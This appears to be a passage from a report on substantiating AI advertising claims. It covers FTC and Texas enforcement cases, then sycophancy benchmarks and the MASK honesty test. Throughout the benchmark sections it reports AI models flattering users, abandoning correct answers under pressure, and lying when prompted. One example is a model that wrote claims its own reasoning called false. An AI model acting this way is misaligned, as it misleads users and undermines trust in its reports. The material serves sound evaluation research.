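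The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. This means tests, studies or other evidence, based on professional expertise, that "have been conducted and evaluated in an objective manner by qualified persons" using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". Where professionals would expect scientific evidence, only tests, analyses, research or studies qualify.

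Workado must have evidence sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" whenever it makes or repeats a claim. The timeliness requirement suits products that change every few months, because a result for last year's model may not support a claim about the current one.

Workado must also keep records that read like a list of the ways an AI test can go wrong. They include:

- the reasons for choosing its methods and metrics;
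- any steps it took to keep training data out of the test data;
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the uses it expects;
- any research or complaints that call a claim into question.

The same file would help support a claim that a model is not sycophantic. For example, if the model saw the test questions in training, its score may reflect memorized answers more than honesty.

Workado paid nothing under the settlement. The FTC said in 2025 that a company that violates such an order can owe up to $53,088 per violation, so the financial risk mostly starts with a second offense.

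The order that the FTC issued to Workado in August 2025 also does not require the company to make its evidence public. The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim.

### IntelliVision and the undefined word

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, which its parent company built into home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. Unlike Workado, it had submitted its algorithms for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that publishes comparisons of face recognition products. The results contradicted the advertising. The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision reports that error rates differed by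 sex and region of birth and that, by one measure of missed matches, the company's algorithms were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested by December 2023.

IntelliVision also claimed to have trained on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

Unlike Workado's order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision accepts only testing as evidence for claims about accuracy or lack of bias. It requires "competent and reliable testing", defined in much the same words as in Workado's order, including methods that are "generally accepted by experts in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". IntelliVision must record the date, method and result of each test, how many images and people it involved, and anything that contradicts the results. It may rely on tests by outsiders.

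People use the word "bias", like "honest", confidently but with different meanings. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners and later its chairman, wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the case did not commit the FTC to any definition of bias. Equal error rates across groups are one possible meaning, he wrote, but others might look at the developers' intentions or at how carefully they had tried to avoid disparities. He argued that if IntelliVision had a particular meaning in mind, it should have stated it. Because it didn't, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

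A company that advertises an "honest" assistant is in the same position, but its claim would be easier to support if it explained what it meant, as in "Honest: in our tests it rarely stated what its own reasoning had rejected." That wording would work less well as a slogan. Ferguson's approach also lets the FTC act without first deciding what honesty is, but companies have to guess which interpretations the FTC will regard as reasonable.

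The IntelliVision case was easy in one respect, because NIST had already run the same test on many competing products and the FTC could compare the company's claims with the published results. A regulator investigating a claim that a product is "half as sycophantic" would find several different tests and would have to argue about which deserved weight.

### DoNotPay, Rytr and the change of administration

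DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer when it drafted documents and gave advice, and had not hired attorneys to check its quality. The case was based on the lack of testing rather than a poor test result. A claim that software matches a professional compares the two, and DoNotPay had measured the performance of at most one of them.

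The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order also covers any other online service the company offers in place of a professional, such as a medical or psychological service, so DoNotPay would need evidence before comparing an AI therapist with a human one. The company also paid $193,000 and had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

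The FTC brought the IntelliVision and DoNotPay cases under President Biden. It finished the Workado case under President Trump. His administration has told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC canceled one, its order against a company called Rytr.

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, and some users generated hundreds or even thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature gave subscribers the means to deceive the public, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC later concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of customers using its reviews to deceive. The tool also had legitimate uses,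 such as producing a first draft for a real customer to edit. Commissioner Ferguson had objected in 2024 that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. The FTC reasoned that the original order burdened innovation without protecting anyone, since it corrected no violation.

The FTC's complaint against Rytr was about what customers might do with the tool and did not accuse the company of exaggerating the tool's abilities. In its decision to set aside the Rytr order, the Commission promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, and it cited DoNotPay as an example. It had also made the Workado order final in August 2025, a month after the White House called for the review. An AI company would therefore take a considerable risk if it treated the Rytr decision as permission to advertise without evidence, though the decision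 does show that a consent order can be set aside when the politics change.

### One severe error in 100,000

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software gives doctors and nurses summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its rate accurately.

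Some arithmetic shows how much evidence such a number needs. Suppose reviewers check n summaries, chosen at random, and find no severe error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

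p ≈ 3/n

A review that finds no severe errors in 1,000 summaries therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised figure. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, or roughly 474,000 if the reviewers found one.

The law does not require 95 percent confidence, but it is the convention in medical research, and a small sample would be inadequate even under a looser standard. Pieces had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so a sample of 300,000 would have been about one in eighteen. Checking them would be expensive. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's chart, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A sample of 300,000 would also be enough only if the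 reviewers caught every severe error. If they missed half, the required sample would double to 600,000.

The arithmetic also depends on what the company is counting. A hospital can't tell from "less than 1 per 100,000" whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or individual facts. If they are sentences and each summary has twenty, the same rate would allow a severe error in one in 5,000 summaries. "Severe" also needs a definition, because a company can lower its severe error rate by reclassifying errors as moderate.

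For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what a metric means and how it was calculated when it advertises one for its generative AI, according to the law firm Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces can use an independent auditor instead, but WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* notes that the auditor's findings must support the advertised claim. Separately, Pieces must tell customers about the type of data and models it used, the product's intended purpose, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and the misuses that could make errors more likely.

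Disclosure or an audit would improve on a bare number. Disclosure lets a hospital with a competent statistician see that a sample was too small. If the hospital has no statistician, an audit can help, provided that the auditor is good and independent. The FTC has been less willing to involve outsiders. When two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked it to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing, the FTC replied that the order's existing terms were enough.

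### The invented advertisement under the six factors

How much evidence a company needs before claiming that its assistant "tells you the truth" or is "half as sycophantic as its leading rival" depends a good deal on the use it markets the assistant for. The table applies the Pfizer factors to a general assistant and to one marketed for medical advice.

| Factor | General assistant | Medical assistant |
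|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | An exact comparison that buyers cannot check, next to a broad claim of truthfulness | The same, with the implied message that the medical advice is sound |
| Product | A cheap subscription for questions of every kind | A health service, with many users who are ill or frightened |
| Consequences if false | Usually minor for one answer, but serious for some users and spread over a great many | Delayed treatment, a wrong dose, possibly death |
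| Benefits if true | Buyers can find a franker assistant, and rivals have a reason to improve | Patients may hear warnings that a more agreeable assistant would soften |
| Cost of evidence | Fairly low, since both assistants can answer thousands of test questions quickly | Higher, since clinicians must prepare cases and judge the answers |
| What experts expect | Unsettled | Strict for effects on health, less settled for a chatbot's manner |

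For the general assistant, the low cost of testing is probably the factor that counts most against an unprepared company. Sycophancy is common enough that measuring it takes far fewer than 300,000 reviews. About 2,400 randomly chosen answers are enough to estimate a rate near 50 percent to within two percentage points, and a company that serves millions of people can afford to review many times that number. It could hardly cite expense as a reason for testing only its own product, or for trying only a few dozen prompts on each product it compared.

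The lack of an agreed test gives the company some freedom in choosing how to measure sycophancy. But even experts who disagree about the best measure would expect a like-for-like comparison, and they would expect the company to choose its measure before seeing which one makes its product look best. A company that met both expectations on two or three respectable tests, and found roughly half the rival's rate on each, would have a decent argument that it had a reasonable basis for its claim. If its rate was half the rival's on one test but nine tenths on another, claiming "half" would be selecting the favorable result, much as POM did.

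The claim "tells you the truth" is harder to support. The consequences of a false claim are moderate for most questions, and the FTC would not expect proof that every answer is correct. But the sycophancy results do not support this claim, and testing accuracy on only a few subjects would leave the company in roughly Workado's position, with a good accuracy figure for a narrower range of material than the claim covers.

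Claims about the medical assistant need much more evidence, because people may be harmed by acting on its answers. Testing it with general questions about quarrels and business plans would show little about whether it gives in to a patient who wants to stop taking a heart drug. The test would have to include such cases, and clinicians would have to grade the answers without knowing which assistant produced them. An average could also hide the most serious failures, since an assistant might flatter half as often as its rival overall and still agree more often with the few patients who are about to do something dangerous. If the company advertised that dangerous agreement occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, then by the 3/n rule it would have to review about 30,000 conversations without finding a single case.

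Even so, the medical company would not necessarily need a clinical trial. POM and Lumos Labs had promised effects on people's bodies and minds, which only studies of people could support. "Half as sycophantic" describes how software behaves, which a company can test by examining the software's answers. If the advertisement also said that patients who use the assistant make better decisions or stay healthier, the company would be claiming the kind of benefit Lumos Labs claimed, and it should expect the FTC to ask for a randomized trial with patients.

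## Testing the claim that an assistant does not flatter its users

A company that wants to call its assistant "half as sycophantic" as a rival can choose from several published tests. Which product looks better can depend on the test, because researchers define sycophancy differently. Some tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer, and others count how often it echoes a user's politics or takes the user's side in a quarrel.

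### Objecting to a correct answer

SycEval, which Aaron Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model drops a right answer when a user objects. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, and a second model then objects. The objection comes in four strengths, each adding to the last: a bare contradiction, then a claim to expertise, a supporting argument and an invented citation. An AI model, called the model judge, scores the answers from before and after the objection against a reference answer.

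The test measures how often an assistant changes a right answer to a wrong one and how often it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Fanous and colleagues call the first kind of change, which is the harmful kind, regressive and the second progressive. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes both.

Reference answers make this kind of test fairly easy to score, but the test covers only part of what people mean by flattery. A model that praises a user's bad business plan can still pass if it keeps its answers to the test questions.

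### Mirrored opinions and personal advice

Older test sets by Ethan Perez and colleagues cover opinions. In each item, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. If equal numbers of users hold each view, a model that ignores their biographies will still match about half of them, so zero is not the natural target.

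ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and several of her colleagues from the chatbot experiments, covers personal advice. It includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, as well as Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. A judge model marks whether each reply validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise. A separate part presents 1,591 disputes, once from each side, to test whether a model gives both people the answer they want by telling each they were not in the wrong.

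Yang and colleagues ran all three tests on three small open models. The table gives the results for the finished versions.

| Model | Right answers abandoned (SycEval) | Opinions mirrored (Perez) | Sycophantic advice (ELEPHANT, average of four measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.6% | 91.7% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.9% | 93.5% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 45.7% | 93.5% | 74.0% |

SmolLM3's developer could report a sycophancy rate of 43 percent or 92 percent, and both figures would accurately describe the result of a published test.

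### Measuring degrees of agreement

A person can move toward someone else's view without endorsing it, for example by telling a hopeful boss that a deal might still work out while privately expecting it to fail. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure such shifts in *Pander Score*. They took 349 claims on subjects such as nutrition, history and the paranormal, and had two models write 32 messages about each. The messages ranged from doubtful to convinced but were meant to contain no new evidence. Each model under test answered every message.

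Two model judges then estimated how much belief in the claim each message and each answer expressed. To put this on a scale from 0 to 1, the judges had to say what a person with that attitude would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here v is the belief in the user's message, c is the belief in the answer, and logit(x) is the log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The Pander Score is 100 times the average β. A score of 0 means that, on average, the user's attitude makes no difference to the answers, and a negative score means that the answers shift away from it.

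Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, the highest among flagship models current in August 2026. If it gives a neutral user an evenly balanced answer about a claim, a user who sounds 80 percent sure of the claim would get an answer that expresses about 60 percent belief, and a user who sounds 20 percent sure would get about 40 percent. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 14, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 7 each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

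Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of asking a question. GLM-5.2 rose to 70 and Claude Fable 5 to 19. One task was to write signs containing an overstated health figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signs but corrected it.

An average near zero can also hide errors in opposite directions. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims but −8 on contested social science, where it leaned slightly against the user.

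### Keeping up the pressure

Botas and colleagues tested single messages, but people who want a particular answer often keep asking for it. In FIGS, the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, a model plays a user who sends five messages and reacts to each reply. The user might want a complaint accusing a coworker of sabotage when the only evidence is a missed deadline.

A model judge scores the whole conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4. It looks for the strongest sentence that favors the user more than the evidence supports. The failure is mild if deleting that sentence would leave the advice unchanged, and serious if deleting it would lead a reader to a different conclusion.

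The researchers tested eight models on 390 sycophancy scenarios and published the results in September 2026. Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 26.2 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49.2 percent of the scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate, at 64.4 percent. About a third of the failures were serious.

These rates do not estimate how often assistants flatter people in everyday use. The researchers wrote two scenarios for each slot and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. This makes the test better at separating good models from bad ones, but an advertiser could not honestly use its results to claim "our assistant flatters people 26 percent of the time".

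### Why a stubborn model can score perfectly

A model that never changed its answers would never abandon a right answer in SycEval, and its Pander Score would be 0. Botas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Such a model would be a poor assistant, because users are sometimes right.

Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Users then object to every answer, correctly in 200 cases and wrongly in 800. The first assistant changes nothing and finishes with 800 right answers. The second abandons 40 right answers but corrects 150 wrong ones, so it finishes with 910. A test that counts only harmful changes gives the first assistant a score of 0 and the second, which is more accurate, a score of 40. A test that counts every change as sycophancy gives them 0 and 190.

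Counting only useful changes would be just as misleading, because a model that always gives in makes every useful change too. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with users who objected and named a different answer. The model adopted the user's answer 78 percent of the time when the user was right and 44 percent when the user was wrong. The gap between these rates indicates how well the model distinguishes good objections from bad ones. A sound test therefore needs both kinds of user, and its results should include both rates.

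*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models were less likely to give up correct answers but not necessarily more likely to accept corrections, so progress on one rate does not guarantee progress on the other.

Some tests penalize good behavior. SYCON Bench counts how often a model changes sides during five rounds of disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 of their own scenarios in which the user presents valid new evidence. The scoring recorded a change of side in 25 of them, but their own judge found nothing wrong with the conversation in 14 of those 25.

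*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) presents SycoDrift, a test that Meta released in October 2026. The test labels users' claims before testing begins and counts agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification, so models are not penalized for agreeing with good reason. But the headline rate excludes undue pushback against valid claims, so a stubborn model could still score well.

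For now, stubbornness seems to be a smaller problem than flattery. None of the eight models in FIGS failed by rejecting good new evidence. That could change if a company trained its assistant to resist objections, and a test in which users are always wrong would not detect the change.

### Warmth without flattery

Tests can also reward coldness by counting kind words as flattery. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 50 pairs of replies to ELEPHANT's prompts. Both replies in a pair opened with the same kind words, but one reached the conclusion the evidence supported and the other sided with the user. ELEPHANT's measure of emotional validation flagged 100 percent of the sound replies and 96 percent of the flattering ones. Its measure of whether a reply accepts the user's premise did much better, flagging 10 percent of the sound replies and 88 percent of the flattering ones.

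Pulipaka and colleagues next told the model to answer 200 people with blunt orders and no sympathy. These replies scored close to the best possible result on ELEPHANT, but 56.5 percent failed the researchers' own measure of whether a reply responds properly to what the person has shared. The researchers were arguing for a competing test and chose instructions that would expose this weakness. Even so, a company that optimized for ELEPHANT alone would have a reason to make its assistant colder.

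Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, takes the finding as a sign that social cues strongly influence how models behave. A company therefore has reason to repeat its sycophancy tests even when it retrains its assistant only to sound friendlier.

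Avoiding sycophancy and responding properly to the person are at least partly separable. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but its failures to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. With an instruction that asked for both firmness and warmth, sycophancy failures were 24.9 percent and the other failures 0.9 percent. The researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

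### Small changes in wording

Gupta and colleagues found two flaws in the wording of SycEval's prompts. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterward. On mathematics questions, it reported sycophancy rates of 61.75 percent for early objections and 56.52 percent for late ones, and Fanous and colleagues attributed the gap to timing. But at the two weaker strengths of objection, the early version names a particular alternative answer, while the late version only tells the model that it is wrong.

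To separate the effect of an objection's timing from the effect of naming an answer, Gupta and colleagues wrote a late objection that also names an answer. They tested it on three small open models, in five combinations of model and question format. Models followed the user 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations. In those three, models gave in less when the objection came first.

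The other flaw is that results can depend on where the test puts the instruction to answer briefly, which makes replies easier to grade. In a multiple-choice version, the researchers moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, also changing its wording slightly. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in more often, by 19.0 points, and Qwen3-4B less often, by 7.8 points. In a follow-up with identical wording and open-ended answers, the move lowered one model's rate by 5.1 points and had no real effect on another's.

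None of these models competes with ChatGPT or Claude, and the effects may be smaller in commercial products. But the reversal between models is the most worrying result for comparative advertising, because even when both products get the same prompts, the way the prompts are arranged may favor one of them.

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on eight versions of each of ELEPHANT's situations. The versions varied how users present themselves, and included a neutral one, a confident one, one that asks for reassurance and one that expresses distress. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so.

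The sensitivity score is the share of pairs of wordings that lead to different verdicts. A model that flatters the user in only one of the eight wordings differs on 7 of the 28 possible pairs, so it scores 0.25. A model that flatters the user in all eight scores 0, the same as one that never flatters, so the score is useful only alongside the ordinary sycophancy rate. An advertiser that tested only neutral questions would miss the users who are anxious for agreement, who probably matter most to anyone worried about flattery.

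### Checking the model judges

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and found five ways of measuring sycophancy. None of the studies had measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Many used language models as judges, which can score thousands of conversations at low cost.

The choice of judge can change a result substantially. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval's strongest objection on 400 questions and had two models grade the same answers. GPT-4o found 93 cases of sycophancy and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 40. The researchers examined 20 of Gemini's 40 cases, which their own judge had cleared. In nine, the tested model had properly corrected a wrong answer. In the other 11, it had kept its position, and the grader had misread an answer phrased differently from the reference.

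Researchers now compare model judges with human raters more often, but the results vary. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model judge agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.14 between human and model ratings of deference, a trait close to sycophancy, across 300 answers. The correlation for guardedness was 0.60.

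A judge that ranks answers correctly may still mismeasure how far apart they are. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had people and models rate replies at five levels of validation. The models reproduced the order of the levels but used the scale differently from people. In the Pander Score, the ranking of models is nearly the same whichever of the two judges does the scoring, but one judge scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on assigned tasks than the other did. Judges like these could support the claim that a product is "less sycophantic than our rival" and still be unreliable evidence that it is "half as sycophantic".

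Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In the FIGS study, three trained raters gave the same score only a little over half the time, although they rarely differed by more than one point. Botas and colleagues recruited raters online to check the main judge for their Pander Score. Raters passed both attention checks on only 45 percent of the ratings, and they completed 71 percent of all ratings faster than the estimated reading time. The researchers kept only the ratings that passed the checks, and the judge matched the consensus of those ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77.

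An advertiser also has to consider whose opinion counts, because the legal test is what reasonable buyers take "sycophantic" to mean. If the researchers who wrote the scoring rules also label the sample, high agreement shows that the judge follows those rules, but not that buyers would call the same answers sycophantic. Buyers may understand the word differently from researchers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who saw more empathy in an AI system's answers also tended to see more sycophancy.

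### What "half as sycophantic" would require

Suppose the company in the invented advertisement gives each assistant 1,000 independent test items. Its own assistant flatters the user in 70 answers (7 percent), and the rival assistant does so in 140 (14 percent). The ratio is 0.5, which matches the advertised figure.

The statistical uncertainty is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is

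√(1/70 − 1/1000 + 1/140 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.139

To get a 95 percent interval, the company multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which gives 0.273, and converts back from logarithms. Since e^0.273 is about 1.31, the interval runs from 0.5 / 1.31 to 0.5 × 1.31, or from about 38 to 66 percent of the rival's rate. The best estimate is half the rival's rate, but the company can claim only "at least a third less" if the claim is to hold across the whole interval. With 10,000 items for each assistant and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 46 and 55 percent.

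The interval depends on the 1,000 items being independent. If they were 125 situations in eight wordings each, and the wording never affected the verdict, the company would have only 125 independent results. The interval would then run from 0.23 to 1.08, and the company could not rule out that the two assistants were equally sycophantic.

The interval also doesn't account for errors by the judge. If the judge missed half of the advertiser's failures and none of the rival's, two assistants that both fail 14 percent of the time would produce the same measured rates of 7 and 14 percent. Testing more items would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

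A different test could reverse the result, and something close to a reversal has happened with real products. Three models appear in both the Pander Score and FIGS, and higher numbers are worse in both.

| Model | Pander Score, conversation | Pander Score, assigned tasks | FIGS, sycophancy failures | FIGS, failures to respond properly to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 | 53.8% | 0.9% |
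| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 | 59.7% | 4.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 | 26.2% | 26.4% |

OpenAI could use the Pander Score to claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is half as sycophantic as Grok 4.6, and xAI could use FIGS to make the same claim with the models reversed. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both gaps are well outside the margins of error.

Both tests may be right. One measures how closely a model's stated belief in a factual claim follows the user's, usually in a single exchange about a public question. The other mostly measures what a model will write or recommend when a user with a personal stake keeps pressing. The last column suggests that Grok 4.6 may resist that pressure partly because it is less attentive to the person. If either company knew of both results and advertised only one, it would not have a reasonable basis for using the word "sycophantic" without qualification.

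### What the evidence should contain

The company should first name the behavior it measured. Batzner and colleagues recommend narrower terms than "sycophancy", such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has tested how people perceive the answers. An advertisement could use plain words, such as "half as likely to drop a correct answer when you object". If the company prefers "sycophancy", it could test against the definition offered by Li and colleagues, but it would need results on facts, opinions, advice and praise.

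The test should also reflect the product's users and what they will ask. In FIGS, failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in science and technology, so a test made up of technical questions would understate the assistant's failure rate. Most published tests use only English, and a company that sells in other languages has to test in those as well.

Test conversations need to match the length of real ones. In FIGS, 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. A company can accurately report results from single exchanges, but it should say that it tested only those, and the results provide little evidence about an assistant that people talk to for an hour.

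Both assistants should run with the settings customers get, including standing instructions, memory and any personality options. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. If that figure held for the invented company's assistant, adding such a profile would double its rate from 7 to 14 percent.

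Testing a rival's consumer app can be difficult because, as Botas and colleagues note, providers' terms often prohibit automated tests. Their own study tested models through the developers' interface. The company would have to get permission, pay people to hold the conversations by hand, or limit its claim to the developer version.

Human raters, including some ordinary buyers, should check a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each assistant, without knowing which assistant wrote which answer. The company should publish the judge's error rates separately for the two assistants, because an average over both would hide a bias toward one.

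Finally, the file should give an interval for the ratio, calculated from the number of independent situations. It should also include results from repeat runs, a second judge and at least one other credible test, and report separate rates for users who were right and users who were wrong.

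## Testing claims of honesty and calibrated confidence

The invented advertisement's first sentence, "Our assistant tells you the truth," needs its own evidence. Buyers could read it as a promise that the assistant is accurate, honest and well calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right). Researchers test these three properties separately.

Marketing copy tends to conflate honesty with calibrated confidence. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page, which offers xAI's model to business customers, credits it with "extremely low hallucination rates" and "consistently truthful and precise responses". The first claim had some support. In a 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an independent firm's test of factual knowledge, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 17 percent. But according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model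 lied on 27 percent of the questions in a test that pressured it to lie, which is hard to reconcile with "consistently truthful".

### How MASK tests for lying

The 27 percent figure comes from a modified version of MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the test in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) after noticing that developers often presented scores for factual knowledge as evidence of honesty. Under their definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends someone to accept it as true.

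Each test item concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers put the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose. For example, a system prompt may give it a role and a reason to mislead, or a user may ask it to continue a half-written article that contains a falsehood. Separately, the testers ask the same question neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no questions, they add two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. If all the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief.

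A model judge then works out what position each response takes, and a program compares the position under pressure with the belief. A mismatch counts as a lie. The comparison does not use the true answer, so a sincere mistake about the mammoths would not count as a lie.

In early 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63 percent of the items, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten prominent models, lied on 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. Later models score much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, four entries have honesty scores between 94 and 96 percent and share first place because their margins of error overlap. Scale Labs, which helped create the test, keeps the leaderboard's 500 items private so that developers can't train on them.

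Rivals and researchers can also run the test using Inspect Evals' open implementation, *MASK*, though they have to request access to the questions. They should not read much into a gap of two or three points between products, which could easily come from the automated judge's errors. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the judge agreed with them 86.4 percent of the time.

### Evasion and role-play

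The honesty score is the share of items on which the model did not lie, so it includes items where the model dodged the question or had no stable belief. A model that lies on 20 of 100 items, states its belief on 50, and either dodges or has no stable belief on the other 30 scores 80 percent. Yet it lied in 20 of the 70 cases where it had a belief and took a position, or 29 percent. A share of 30 percent is realistic, since Scale Labs puts evasive and no-belief responses at roughly 25 to 35 percent across models.

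A reader raised this problem in a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades should score 0 percent for lying, since the test is about outright lies. That is reasonable for a study of lying, but an advertiser who turned such a score into "tells you the truth 80 percent of the time" would be making a false claim, because the 80 percent could include evasions.

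The treatment of role-play has an even larger effect. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent, about one fortieth of Grok 4.20's. But xAI had switched to a version of the test called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The new model may well be more honest, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the new grading. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the Grok business published under its newer name, SpaceXAI, reports that the rate on the rectified test rose to 1.90 percent for the next model.

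The same grading decision could affect Anthropic's scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports a lower MASK honesty rate than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. That model scored 95.4 percent, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of an earlier card. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's reasoning described these claims as false but fairly harmless, and it wrote them anyway. SpaceXAI's rule might excuse some of those responses as role-play, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

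There is a good argument for excusing falsehoods in obvious role-play. People often ask for villains' speeches and mock advertisements, and an assistant that refused would be tiresome without being more honest. Ren and colleagues had tried to leave out openly fictional requests for this reason. But a company grading its own model decides which role-play is "obvious", and someone reading the finished text may never see the instruction that produced it.

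MASK also covers more than the lies that concern the buyer of a consumer assistant. Some of its items test whether a model will lie to the user, but in others the user wants the lie, and the likely victims are the people who read the resulting press release or post. The claim "tells you the truth" concerns only lies to the user, which Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.1 comes closer to measuring. In about 4,100 simulated investigations, other models probed Mythos 5.1 for behavior that included deceiving users without being asked to, leaving out important facts and claiming to have finished work that it hadn't. Anthropic concluded that the model was somewhat more honest than its predecessors. The same system card could therefore supply evidence for "our most honest model", from the audit, or for "less honest under pressure", from the MASK results, and an advertiser who quoted only the audit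 would be leaving out the contrary evidence.

### Whether a neutral answer is a belief

MASK depends on treating a model's neutral answers as its beliefs. Skeptics can object that a language model produces likely text in every setting, so neither its neutral answers nor its answers under pressure show what it "really" thinks. On this view, the test measures inconsistency, and calling that inconsistency lying adds no information.

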